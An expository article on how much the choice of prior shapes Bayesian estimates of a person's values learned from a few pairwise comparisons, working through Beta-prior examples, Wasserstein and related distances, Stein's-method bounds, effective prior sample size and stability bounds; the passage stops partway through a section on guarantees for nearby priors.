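# How much the prior matters when human values are inferred from a few comparisons

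## Learning what someone values from a few comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. It might be used to learn how close to a person a robot can carry a hot drink, or whether a language model's user likes short answers or thorough ones. Few people could write such values down as a formula, so the usual approach is to show a person pairs of options, record which one she prefers in each pair, and fit a numerical model of her values to her answers.

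Bayesian versions of this approach start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible models, and update it as answers come in rather than choosing a single model. The prior often matters little after thousands of answers, but it can decide the result when there are only five or ten. Two designers who pick different but defensible priors can then end up with systems that produce different estimates of the same person's values and treat her differently.

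### Rewards, priors and Bayes' rule

A reward function is a rule that gives each option or outcome a number for how much the person values it. If every outcome had its own unrelated number, a handful of answers would teach a learner almost nothing, so most methods assume some structure. The common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a measurable aspect of the outcome:

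r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Here φ₁ to φₖ are the features of outcome x, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights the person puts on them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. Its features include the arm's distance from a laptop, its height above the table, its distance from a human and how upright the cup stays. A positive weight on distance from the human means the person wants the arm to keep away from the human, and a zero weight on distance from an apple means the apple is irrelevant. The reward for a whole movement is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. Designers can write the features by hand, train a network to produce them, or extract them from a language model given a description of the task.

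Once the features are fixed, the learner only has to estimate k weights. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a relatively small number of comparisons can in principle be enough if the true reward is linear in known properties. This condition matters because no choice of weights can express a concern that the feature list leaves out.

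Write π(r) for the prior probability of a reward function r, D for the answers collected so far, and L(D | r) for the likelihood, which is the probability of those answers if r is the person's true reward function. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after the update:

posterior(r | D) = L(D | r) π(r) / Z, with Z = ∫ L(D | r) π(r) dr

Z, called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. Z also measures how well the prior predicted the answers, since it is large when the prior puts most of its weight on reward functions that make those answers probable. Two learners who see the same answers and use the same likelihood have the same L, but they can differ in π and therefore in Z. If the prior gives a reward function probability zero, its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the person answers.

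### From rewards to answers

The likelihood requires some assumption about how a person's values produce her answers. Nearly all the work on comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, she picks A half the time. A difference of 1 in A's favour raises the chance to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. The model therefore allows for inconsistent answers, which are most common when the options are close in value. It treats the answers as independent given r, so the likelihood of a series of answers is the product of their probabilities. Because only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the predicted answers, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover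 from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). People may not answer this way, which is a separate source of error that interacts with the choice of prior.

People often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Pukdee and colleagues give this standard reason for asking people to compare options rather than score them out of ten. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, add that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, whereas "A is better than B" has one meaning.

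*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons (2015)* reports seven experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 100 workers in each. Half the versions of each task asked for numbers and half asked for comparisons. The experimenters then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure errors in both the same way. Workers who compared finished faster in all seven tasks and made fewer errors in six. When they judged the areas of circles, for example, their error rate was 6%, against 17% for the converted numbers. In the seventh task, which was about advertising taglines, comparisons had the higher error rate, 44% against 42%. That task had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement among workers, and it is closer to a question of values than the area of a circle is. In the only other task without correct answers, judging the relevance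 of image-search results, comparisons had the lower error rate, 31% against 35%.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because the same experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more on the rankings from comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, on a scale from 0 to 1) than on those from ratings (0.697). But the comparisons gave only an order in arbitrary units, so the researchers needed ratings to place the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5.

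Rating options singly and comparing them in pairs may not measure the same judgement. In *Peering Through Preferences (2023)*, annotators scored responses both ways, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. So the case for comparisons is fairly good for ordering options but weak for learning how good they are in absolute terms.

### Two learners and one person

In the smallest useful example, an assistant can answer one person in style A or style B, and it occasionally asks her which she prefers. Let p be the probability that she says A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a prior on p is also a prior on that difference. For example, p = 0.8 corresponds to a difference of about 1.39, and p = 0.5 to a difference of zero.

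A convenient prior for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1) and a mean of a / (a + b). Two learners start out with opposite opinions:

- The optimist holds Beta(4,1), with mean 0.8, and expects her to like A.
- The pessimist holds Beta(1,4), with mean 0.2, and expects her to like B.

Suppose she then says A on w occasions and B on l occasions. The likelihood is p^w (1−p)^l. Multiplying it by the prior density adds w and l to the prior's exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + w, b + l). Statisticians call such a prior conjugate because the posterior belongs to the same family. Davidson and Solomon (1973), in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*, used conjugate priors for comparisons. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a Beta prior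 on the probability that a person prefers one response of a language model to another. Their default is Beta(1,1), which treats every value of p alike. They chose it because data for a more specific prior are hard to collect.

Now suppose she chooses A in four of her five answers. The figures below are calculated from the update rule, not measured in an experiment.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
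| Prior | Beta(4,1), mean 0.8 | Beta(1,4), mean 0.2 |
| Posterior | Beta(8,2), mean 0.8 | Beta(5,5), mean 0.5 |
| Posterior probability that p is above 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Evidence Z for these five answers | 1/18, about 0.056 | 2/315, about 0.006 |

Each prior acts in the update like five earlier answers, split four to one in one direction or the other, so it carries as much weight as the five real answers. The optimist expected four in five answers to favor A, which matches the real answers, so the mean stays the same and the spread shrinks. The pessimist's prior counts as four answers for B and one for A. Adding the real answers, four for A and one for B, gives a tie at five each.

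The last row shows that her answers were 8.75 times as probable under the optimist's prior as under the pessimist's, which is a reason to trust the optimist's prior more. Neither learner takes this into account, because each divides by its own Z and uses Bayes' rule only to compare reward functions within its own prior. Comparing the two priors would require a larger model that includes both.

### Why the answers stay few

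An assistant learning someone's values usually cannot ask 10,000 questions. If it could, few people would worry about its prior. A system that serves one user has to learn from that user, whose time and attention are limited. Merker and colleagues start from the observation that people who teach a robot attend well to some features of a task and neglect others. Work on training agents from comparisons typically assumes that only a few questions can be asked, and *UBP2 (2026)* is one of the methods designed for that limit. Hong and colleagues train their model to adapt to a new set of preferences from between 1 and 16 example comparisons.

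Data on moral choices is also scarce because people face some of these choices so rarely. A person may decide about a dying relative's treatment only once in her life. Hypothetical questions can supply some of the missing data, but relying on them means assuming that her answers match what she would choose in real life.

Expert judgement costs money, and the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of items. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs. Zhao and colleagues asked about 612 pairs in each of three categories to keep the workload manageable, but with five experts per category judging five qualities, they still collected 45,900 judgements. Many comparisons also provide little useful information. Goldberger and Rudi observe that comparing what turn out to be the two worst candidates does little to identify the best.

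### The full procedure in one system

The two learners have one unknown number to estimate. A real system has many, and no simple formula gives the posterior. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known early example of doing the whole calculation on a hard task. Its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns to play Atari video games without access to the score. The input is 12 recorded games, none played very well, and a ranking of them, which gives 66 pairwise comparisons. The ranking came from the true game scores, not from people, so the experiment tests the inference without human error in the rankings.

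The procedure runs as follows.

1. A neural network learns to turn each screen into 64 numbers. It trains on the ranking and on side tasks that need no labels, such as guessing which action led from one screen to the next. These numbers are the features, and they stay fixed from then on.
2. The reward of a screen is a weighted sum of the 64 features, and the reward of a recording is the total over its screens.
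3. The Bradley–Terry model gives the likelihood of the 66 comparisons for any choice of weights.
4. The prior admits only weight vectors of length one under which the worst recording has a total reward of at least zero. It treats all the vectors it admits alike.
5. A random walk draws samples from the posterior. At each step the program proposes a slightly different weight vector and computes likelihood times prior for the new vector and the old one. It accepts the new one if the ratio exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. Z appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels, so the program never has to compute it.

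Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. The older method had to train a game-playing agent for every candidate reward function, and Brown and colleagues estimated that it would need more than ten hours to draw a single sample. Agents trained on the average of the sampled reward functions beat the best recording in all five games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, they averaged about 391 points, compared with 32 for the best recording.

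The samples also showed how much 66 comparisons had left undetermined. In Breakout, a policy that never releases the ball scores zero, but its average predicted reward was 41.2, well above the 13.9 predicted for a policy that actually scored about 41 points. The estimate for the idle policy depended on the prior, the learned features and whatever the first 12 recordings implied about doing nothing. Brown and colleagues then added two recordings to the ranking, one from the idle policy as the worst and one from a strong policy as the best, which provided 25 more comparisons. The prediction for the idle policy fell to −5.0.

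Brown and colleagues chose the prior in step 4 because infinitely many reward functions fit any set of rankings, and they wanted ones that an agent could train on. But the prior gives probability zero to every weight vector that makes the worst recording's total negative, and no further ranking can restore those vectors. Newer methods also need a starting distribution. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences (2026)*, for instance, the learner keeps a distribution over the parameters of a reward model and updates it after each answer.

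### Prior sensitivity

Prior sensitivity is how much the posterior, or a conclusion drawn from it, changes when the prior changes and the answers stay the same. It depends on the conclusion. After five answers, the optimist's and pessimist's estimates of p differ by 0.3, but their probabilities that she prefers A more often than not differ by 0.48, because one is almost certain that she does and the other thinks it about as likely as not.

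So we need a measure of the distance between two distributions. The main candidate is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a designer knows the distance between two priors, can they bound the distance between the posteriors before asking anything? If no single prior is clearly right, what range of conclusions do all the reasonable ones allow? More answers should narrow that range, but how fast, and which disagreements would remain even after an unlimited number of comparisons? Some of the error may come from the assumed model of how people answer, and a better prior may not fix it. The practical questions are where designers get their priors, how much the choice of prior has changed results in experiments, and what a system should do, or ask next, while the optimist and the pessimist still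 disagree.

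## How far apart two priors leave the learner

The gap between the optimist's and the pessimist's beliefs about p, the chance that the person prefers A, depends on which question they have to answer. A designer could list the gap for each possible question, or summarize the disagreement in one number by using a distance between distributions. Statisticians use several such distances, and the choice matters because two learners can be almost as far apart as possible on one and nearly identical on another.

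### Four distances

Let P and Q be two distributions over the same unknown quantity, with densities f and g.

- Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It equals ½ ∫ |f − g| and lies between 0 and 1.
- Hellinger distance is √(1 − ∫ √(f g)). The integral measures how much the two densities overlap, so this distance also runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
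- Kullback–Leibler divergence is KL(P‖Q) = ∫ f ln(f / g), the average under P of the log of the ratio of the densities. It has no upper limit. KL(P‖Q) usually differs from KL(Q‖P), so it is not a distance in the strict sense.
- Wasserstein distance (W1), the least average distance that probability must move, equals for a single unknown number the area between the cumulative distribution functions, ∫ |F − G|, where F(x) and G(x) are the probabilities that P and Q give to values up to x.

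The figures below come from applying these formulas to the two learners, before any answers and after the person has chosen A in four of five answers.

| | Before any answers | After five answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.875 | 0.71 |
| Hellinger | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| KL(optimist‖pessimist) | 5.5 | 2.61 |
| KL(pessimist‖optimist) | 5.5 | 2.17 |
| W1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Every figure falls, but W1 halves while total variation drops by less than a fifth. After five answers, the learners disagree most about whether p lies above 0.67. The optimist gives this a probability of 84.7% and the pessimist 13.5%.

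Total variation and Hellinger distance measure how much two distributions overlap, so they can't show how far apart the distributions are once they no longer overlap. Suppose two learners have seen enough answers to know the reward difference r(A) − r(B) almost exactly. Their posteriors are normal with means 1.00 and 1.01, and both have a standard deviation of 0.001. The means are ten standard deviations apart, so the posteriors barely overlap. Total variation and Hellinger distance both exceed 0.9999, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 50, but W1 is only 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one learner predicts that the person will choose A 73.1% of the time and the other predicts 73.3%, so they agree for almost any practical purpose.

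Total variation can also be small when W1 is large. Suppose one learner's posterior is tightly centred on a reward difference of zero, and a second learner's is the same except that it puts 1% of its probability on a difference of −100. Total variation is only 0.01, because no event's probability differs by more than that. W1 is 1, because 1% of the probability has to move 100 units. If the designer cares about expected reward, W1 is the better guide here, because that 1% lowers the expected difference by 1.

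The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives probability zero to something that P allows, though KL(Q‖P) can be small. Brown and colleagues' prior for Atari games gave some weight vectors zero probability. If another learner's prior allows those vectors, its divergence from their learner stays infinite, whatever rankings both learners receive. KL divergence is therefore good for detecting priors that rule things out, but it is a poor measure of ordinary disagreement.

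Hellinger distance is useful mainly for calculation. The overlap between two predictions for n independent answers is the overlap for one answer raised to the power n, so it is easy to compute for a long series.

Some inequalities connect the four. Total variation never exceeds √(KL/2), which is Pinsker's inequality. If all possible values lie in an interval of length D, W1 never exceeds D times the total variation. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation, which guarantees a small W1 on a bounded scale. The reverse doesn't hold, as the two narrow posteriors show, and with few answers the bounds can be too loose to be informative. For the two learners after five answers, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.04 on total variation, which is already at most 1 by definition.

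Most work on the effect of priors at a fixed number of answers uses W1. In *The Wasserstein Impact Measure (WIM)*, Ghaderinezhad, Ley and Serrien (2020) choose it partly because total variation ignores which values are close to each other. They also find W1 easy to interpret.

### The units of reward

W1 is measured in the units of the unknown quantity. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the W1 between two posteriors over rewards also grows tenfold, while the other three measures don't change. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes a unit, since a reward difference of 1 in A's favor always means a 73% chance of choosing A, but rescaling the learned rewards before training an agent on them rescales W1 too. A statement that two reward posteriors are "within 0.1" therefore can't be interpreted without the scale of the rewards.

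Mikhaeil and Green (2025), in *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, face the same problem. They measure how far a study moves a research community from its prior to its posterior, using the Wasserstein-2 distance (W2), which averages the squared distances moved and then takes the square root. For two normal distributions it has a simple form:

W2 = √((μ₁ − μ₀)² + (σ₁ − σ₀)²)

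Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the means and σ₀ and σ₁ the standard deviations. One of their examples is a field experiment on whether lawn signs win votes. They suppose a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 percentage points, and the experiment gives a posterior with mean 2.2 and standard deviation 1.6. The distance between the two is 4.0 points. To make such distances comparable, they suggest dividing by the prior's standard deviation, which gives about 0.8 here. A study that removed all uncertainty and left the mean unchanged would score 1. The same division works for two priors. The optimist's and the pessimist's priors both have a standard deviation of 0.163, so the gap of 0.3 after five answers is about 1.8 prior standard deviations.

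An older measure avoids units. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring what is learned from an experiment by how much the distribution becomes concentrated. The results can be added across studies, unlike Wasserstein distances. But as Mikhaeil and Green point out, the measure is insensitive to changes in the mean, which makes it unsuitable here. The optimist's and pessimist's priors are mirror images and equally concentrated, so comparing their concentration would show no difference between them.

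### Duality

W1 has a second definition, which explains much of its appeal. A function h has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that

W1(P, Q) = sup | E_P[h] − E_Q[h] |

where E_P[h] is the average of h under P, and the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The cheapest way of moving the probability thus costs exactly as much as the largest disagreement over any such function.

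Half of this is easy to prove. Any plan for moving P onto Q pairs a value X drawn from P with a value Y drawn from Q. Then |E[h(X)] − E[h(Y)]| is at most the average of |h(X) − h(Y)|, which is at most the average of |X − Y|. So the average distance moved under any plan is at least the disagreement over h. The harder half is proving that the smallest average distance over all plans equals the largest disagreement over all allowed h.

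*Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (Anastasiou, Barp and colleagues, 2021) surveys distances of this form, which differ only in the set of functions they use. Using the functions that equal 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere gives total variation. Choosing a distance therefore means choosing which questions the two learners should nearly agree on.

A designer can use W1 to limit how far the two learners can disagree. If a quantity has Lipschitz constant L, their expected values for it differ by at most L × W1. The Bradley–Terry probability is a function of the reward difference, and its steepest slope is ¼. If two posteriors are 0.01 apart in reward difference, their predicted chances that the person picks A differ by at most 0.0025. For the two narrow posteriors above, their predictions differ by about 0.002.

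The guarantee doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, because the answer jumps from 0 to 1 and a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the two narrow posteriors instead had means of −0.005 and +0.005, W1 would still be 0.01, but one learner would be virtually certain that the person prefers B, and the other that she prefers A. If the system only has to report which option she likes better, total variation describes the disagreement properly and W1 understates it. If it has to serve her well, W1 is closer to what matters, since a mistake between options of such similar value does her very little harm.

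It also doesn't cover quantities that grow faster than a straight line, such as squared error on an unbounded scale. Mikhaeil and Green rely on W2 for those. They use Cédric Villani's theorem that any continuous function growing no faster than a square has similar averages under two distributions that are close enough in W2.

### An exact distance for the two learners

Computing W1 between two posteriors usually takes numerical work. But if the ratio of one prior to the other only rises, or only falls, across the whole range of the unknown, then W1 equals the difference between the posterior means after any set of answers.

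Both learners multiply their priors by the same likelihood, so the likelihood cancels when one posterior is divided by the other. The ratio of the posteriors is then the ratio of the priors times a constant, and the answers cannot change whether it rises or falls. When the ratio rises throughout, the posterior in the numerator gives less probability than the other to values below any given point. The two cumulative curves therefore never cross, so the area between them is the difference between the means.

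For the optimist and the pessimist, the ratio of the priors is (p / (1 − p))³, which rises from 0 to infinity. After w answers for A and l for B, with n = w + l, the posterior means are (4 + w) / (n + 5) and (1 + w) / (n + 5). Subtracting gives

W1 = 3 / (n + 5)

The count w has dropped out, so the distance depends on how many answers the person gives, not on what they are. It is 0.6 before any answers, 0.3 after 5, 0.1 after 25 and 0.01 after 295. The designer can calculate these distances before asking any questions.

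The answers cancel out of the gap between the two posterior means because each prior's parameters add up to 5. After n comparisons, any two Beta priors with the same total s and first parameters a₁ and a₂ give posterior means that differ by |a₁ − a₂| / (n + s). If the totals differ, the gap also depends on the answers.

The distance between the learners also depends on the scale. The Bradley–Terry model works with the reward difference ln(p / (1 − p)), and a learner that plans with rewards needs its posterior on that scale. The ratio of the two densities still rises throughout, so W1 is still the difference between the means, now taken over the reward difference. Before any answers the learners are 3.67 apart. After five answers the gap is 1.40 if she chose one option three times and the other twice, 1.59 if she split them four to one, and 2.27 if all five went the same way. On the probability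 scale the gap is 0.3 in all three cases. Near 0 and 1, a small change in p corresponds to a large change in reward, so after one-sided answers the learners differ more about how strongly she prefers the winner.

Other families of priors have ratios that only rise or only fall. *Distances between nested densities* (Ley, Reinert and Swan, 2015) gives an example. To shift the mean of a prior while otherwise changing it as little as possible, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a designer multiplies the old density by e^(λx), for some number λ, and rescales it. That factor only rises or only falls, so the exact result applies to the old and new priors whatever the data.

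### Bounds from Stein's method

When the ratio of the priors rises in some places and falls in others, the difference in posterior means is only a lower bound on W1, because two posteriors can share a mean and still differ in spread. Ley and colleagues give an upper bound, using a technique that Charles Stein introduced in the early 1970s for comparing distributions without computing their normalising constants.

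Their bound requires one new object, the Stein kernel. For a posterior with density f₁ and mean m₁ it is

τ₁(x) = (1 / f₁(x)) ∫ (m₁ − y) f₁(y) dy, with y running from the lowest possible value up to x

The kernel is never negative, and its average under f₁ is the variance, so it acts as a variance that can change with x. For a normal distribution it is constant and equals the variance. For Beta(a, b) it is x(1 − x) / (a + b).

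In the following argument, ρ is the second prior divided by the first, and E₂ denotes an average under the second posterior.

1. For any smooth function φ that behaves well at the ends of the range, define T₁φ = (φ f₁)′ / f₁. Its average under the first posterior is zero, because the integral of the derivative vanishes. Define T₂ in the same way from the second posterior.
2. The difference T₂φ − T₁φ is φ times the derivative of ln ρ. The likelihood and both learners' evidence terms Z have cancelled.
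3. Take any h with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and find the φ for which T₁φ equals h minus its average under the first posterior. Averaging under the second posterior shows that the two learners' expected values of h differ by E₂[φ (ln ρ)′], apart from the sign.
4. The size of this φ never exceeds the Stein kernel τ₁. Duality then turns a bound for every h into a bound on W1.

The result is

|E₂[τ₁ (ln ρ)′]| ≤ W1 ≤ E₂[τ₁ |(ln ρ)′|]

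The left-hand side is the difference between the posterior means. The two sides differ only in where the absolute value is taken, so they are equal when ρ never changes direction. Ley and colleagues proved this for a flat first prior, in which case W1 measures how far the chosen prior moves the learner from where the answers alone would put it. Ghaderinezhad and Ley (2018), in *A general measure of the impact of priors in Bayesian statistics*, extended it to any two priors, which a designer needs to compare two candidates.

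Comparing the optimist's prior, Beta(4,1), with a flat one after four answers for A and one for B gives a quick check of the bounds. The flat learner's posterior is Beta(5,2), with Stein kernel p(1 − p) / 7. The derivative of the log of the prior ratio is 3/p, so the product of the two is 3(1 − p) / 7. The optimist's posterior mean is 0.8, so the product's average under that posterior is 3 × 0.2 / 7, or 0.086. The product is never negative, so the upper and lower bounds are both 0.086. The posterior means, 0.8 and 0.714, differ by the same amount.

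After the same answers, the pessimist's posterior is 0.214 from the flat learner's, two and a half times as far as the posterior from the other prior. The two priors are equally strong, but the answers contradict the pessimist's and support the other.

The usefulness of the upper bound depends on how it is simplified. For binomial data (counts of yes-or-no outcomes) and a Beta prior, Ley and colleagues give one version that yields 0.086 in this example and a looser one, in their introduction, that yields 0.77. Both are valid, but on a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.77 is almost no use to a designer. A coarser general bound, the steepest slope of the posterior ratio multiplied by the variance of the flat learner's posterior, yields 0.18.

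For Beta priors, the bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n because the Stein kernel does. Ghaderinezhad and Ley find this rate in binomial, normal and Poisson models, even when every outcome in the binomial data is the same. At any particular n, though, the data do affect the bounds. The clearest case is a normal prior with mean μ and variance δ² for the mean of n normal measurements, each with variance σ². Ley and colleagues show that W1 from the flat learner's posterior is at least

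σ² |x̄ − μ| / (nδ² + σ²)

where x̄ is the average measurement, and that it exceeds this by at most a term of order n^(−3/2). The further the measurements fall from the prior's mean, the more the prior matters. With five measurements, both variances equal to 1 and a discrepancy of 1, the bounds are 0.167 and 0.232. The true distance is 0.167.

The bounds are loose when the optimist's prior is compared with the Haldane prior, which statisticians use to express complete uncertainty. The Haldane prior has a density proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)). Its total is infinite, but it yields a proper posterior once the person has chosen each option at least once. After four answers for A and one for B, that posterior is Beta(4,1). The optimist's posterior, Beta(8,2), is narrower but has the same mean, 0.8, so the lower bound is 0. The simplified upper bound that Ghaderinezhad and Ley give for this pair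 of priors is 0.32, and the theorem's own upper bound, without the simplification, is 0.097. Direct integration gives a distance of 0.035.

The method also requires the range of values that one prior allows to lie inside the range that the other allows. If one designer rules out p below 0.3 and another rules out p above 0.7, the theorem doesn't apply. The method handles only one unknown number, which is enough for the assistant with two styles but not for the robot arm with several feature weights or the Atari experiment with 64. According to Anastasiou and colleagues, Mijoule and others have since extended the argument to several parameters. The bounds also compare only two specified priors, which is easier than covering every prior close to a chosen one.

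### Computing the distance by simulation

Ghaderinezhad and colleagues compute W1 directly instead of bounding it, and call the result the Wasserstein Impact Measure. If both cumulative distribution functions are available, they numerically integrate the gap between them. If not, they draw samples from each posterior, much as Brown and colleagues drew reward functions with a random walk, and match the two sets so that the average distance between paired samples is as small as possible. Neither method requires the priors to have nested ranges.

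They tested the method on three simple models, drawing 1,000 datasets for each setting and 10,000 samples from each posterior. The Poisson model, which describes counts of events, is the most informative test because a formula gives the exact distance for many pairs of priors. With only ten observations per dataset, the median error was 0.08% of the true value. In the binomial model, they compared several Beta priors with a flat one, using 10 to 200 observations. The computed distance was always very close to the lower bound, and they concluded that the upper bound is probably too cautious. For the variance of a normal distribution, the two bounds and the computed value were nearly equal.

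These tests suggest that the arithmetic is sound in easy cases, with one parameter and standard priors. None of them uses preference data. The lower bound also won't always be such a good estimate, as the comparison between the optimist and the Haldane prior shows.

Two applications to data are closer to what a designer would do. In the first, Ghaderinezhad and colleagues estimated the skewness of a distribution from a well-known set of 50 simulated values, for which the usual method without a prior gives an infinite estimate. They tried six priors from the literature. The posteriors from two informative priors, one normal and one skew-normal, were only 0.04 apart, so choosing between them hardly mattered. The posterior from a flat prior was 1.6 to 3.1 away from each of the others. A designer could use a table of such distances to see which choices of prior need justifying.

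The second application fits a logistic curve to the results of a toxicity experiment with four doses and five subjects per dose. Mathematically, this is close to preference learning, because the Bradley–Terry model with weighted features is a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. The distance between the posteriors from a flat prior and a standard, mildly informative prior was 6.11 for the slope of the curve but only 0.028 for the dose that kills half the subjects, which is the figure a toxicologist wants. The two distances are in different units, so their ratio is meaningless, but each can be judged by whether a difference of that size matters in its own units. A prior that strongly affects a parameter may barely affect the conclusion that depends on it. For a preference learner, that conclusion could be the predicted reward of a policy it is considering.

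For several parameters, Ghaderinezhad and colleagues also give a formula that integrates the gap between joint cumulative distribution functions over all the parameters at once. This isn't a Wasserstein distance, because doubling the scale of all m parameters multiplies it by 2^m, whereas W1 only doubles. Matching samples avoids this error but becomes less accurate as the number of parameters grows. With dozens of reward weights, even a very large sample gives a poor estimate of the joint distance. It is more sensible to compute W1 for one quantity at a time, and Ghaderinezhad and colleagues also recommend looking at each parameter separately.

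They compared their measure with Neutrality, which Jouni Kerman proposed in 2011. Neutrality is the posterior probability that the unknown lies below the value that best fits the data, and a figure near ½ indicates a prior that favors neither direction. After the five answers, the best-fitting p is 0.8. Neutrality is 0.44 for the optimist and 0.98 for the pessimist, which correctly identifies the pessimist's prior as the one with a strong influence. Neutrality needs no second prior for comparison, but it fails when every answer goes the same way, because the best-fitting p is then 0 or 1 and all priors get the same score. This happens often with few comparisons. A person who prefers A with probability 0.8 will choose it five times in a row about a third of the time.

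### How many answers a prior is worth

A distance of 0.3 may mean little to somebody deciding how many questions to ask. Effective prior sample size measures a prior's strength in observations. In the standard example, measurements have variance σ² and the prior for their mean has variance σ²/r. After n measurements the posterior variance is σ²/(n + r), as if the learner had seen r more, so the prior counts as r observations. For a Beta prior, the usual count is the sum of its two parameters, which is five for both the optimist and the pessimist.

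Any count like this, however simple, depends on the starting prior, because there is no universal prior that contains no information. It takes five answers to turn the Haldane prior into Beta(4,1), but a learner with a flat prior would get there after only three, all for A.

Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2021), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, distinguish how much information a prior contains from how much it changes the result. If the prior's mean lies far from the data, the prior can shift the posterior mean much further than r typical observations would.

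After the five answers, three more for A would give the flat learner exactly the optimist's current posterior, and three more for B would give it the pessimist's. Measured in answers, the two priors are equally strong. But the flat learner gives a 42% chance to three As in a row and only a 5% chance to three Bs, so the pessimist's prior stands in for much less likely answers than the optimist's does. If she goes on choosing A four times in five, the pessimist will need 55 answers in total before its posterior mean comes within 0.05 of 0.8.

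Early definitions measured only the information in the prior. Clarke's 1996 method, as Jones and colleagues describe it, finds the imaginary dataset that would bring a baseline prior as close as possible to the actual prior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and uses the size of that dataset as the measure. Morita and colleagues' 2008 method also matches the prior to an imaginary posterior, but it averages over imaginary datasets instead of picking one. Neither method uses the analyst's actual data. Reimherr and colleagues made the important change in 2014 by comparing the posteriors from two priors and calculating how many more observations one needs to do as well as the other. Their method resamples the real data and requires a good estimate of the true value, so it works poorly for small samples, where the prior matters most.

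Jones and colleagues keep the observed data fixed. In outline, they update the prior of interest on the data, and the baseline prior on the same data plus some simulated future observations. They then find the number of extra observations that brings the two posteriors closest in Wasserstein distance. They also do the reverse, updating the prior of interest on the extra observations instead. If that gives a closer match, the count is negative, meaning the baseline is the more influential prior. The final figure is the average over many simulations. The method sets no minimum sample size, so a designer could apply it after five comparisons.

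The sample-size figure varies a great deal. On the 50 skewed values, Ghaderinezhad and colleagues found that the counts from individual simulations spread widely on both sides of zero, and in their binomial tests the average remained erratic even over 1,000 datasets. They count this against the method. Jones and colleagues reply that the impact of a prior does vary from one dataset to another. The learners' results partly support this, since the same five answers moved one learner two and a half times as far from the flat learner as the other. But variation between datasets doesn't explain the spread for a single dataset, which comes from the simulated future observations. W1 uses no simulated answers, so it is the steadier measure of how far apart two priors have left a learner. Designers more often ask how many real answers a prior is equivalent to, and the sample size gives a rougher answer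 to that question.

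## Guarantees for all priors close to a chosen one

The bounds from Stein's method compare two priors that somebody has already written down. More often a designer has a single prior, thinks it is roughly right and wonders how much harm a small error in it could do. If the prior is off by at most δ, how far off can the posterior be? The answer has to cover every prior within δ of the chosen one, including priors that nobody would propose. The designer therefore needs a multiplier K for which

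distance between posteriors ≤ K × distance between priors

holds for all of them. K is a Lipschitz constant, except that the inputs and outputs are whole distributions instead of numbers.

### Sprungk's bounds

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, found such multipliers for Bayesian inference in general. They require a likelihood L that never exceeds 1, which holds for comparisons because L is the probability of the observed answers. Dividing L by its largest value leaves the posterior unchanged and makes the bounds as tight as possible. Z and Z̃ below are therefore the evidence under the chosen prior and the alternative, calculated after that division.

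In total variation the result is

distance between posteriors ≤ (2 / Z) × distance between priors

and in Wasserstein distance it is

W1 between posteriors ≤ (1 + D·Lip)² / min(Z, Z̃)² × W1 between priors

D is the diameter of the space, the largest distance between any two possible values of the unknown, and Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the likelihood. The W1 bound requires both to be finite, while the total variation bound needs no further assumption.

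Both multipliers grow as the evidence shrinks, and for total variation this growth comes from Bayes' rule itself. Suppose a person answers questions about five unrelated pairs, and the prior gives each of her answers a probability of ½, so the five together have probability Z = 1/32. An alternative prior lowers every probability by 1% and moves the total removed to one reward function under which all five answers were certain. The two priors are 0.01 apart in total variation. After the update, the favored reward function has a probability of 0.01 / (0.99/32 + 0.01), or 24%. It rises this much because it gave the answers a probability of 1, while the original prior gave them only 1/32.

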